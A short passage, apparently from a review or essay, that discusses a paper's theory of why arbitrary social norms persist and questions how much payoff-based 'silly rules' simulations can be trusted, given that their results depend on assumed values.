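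The same paper lists historical accident, signalling value and entrenched power as reasons why arbitrary norms persist. Its own theory is that people mostly decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, and that they learn the answer from their culture. They would keep and enforce a food taboo because that is what people like them do, without needing to calculate whether the group is worth belonging to. This explanation seems closer to how most people experience such rules. But it fits almost any set of customs, so it does little to predict which groups should have many silly rules and which should have few.

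The paper also criticises theories that explain norms by payoffs, because the modeller has to choose the payoffs and small changes in their ordering can reverse the results. The silly-rules simulations are open to the same criticism, since their results depend on how much signalling reduces a punisher's payoff. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this reduction in a real group relative to what its members stand to lose from a theft.
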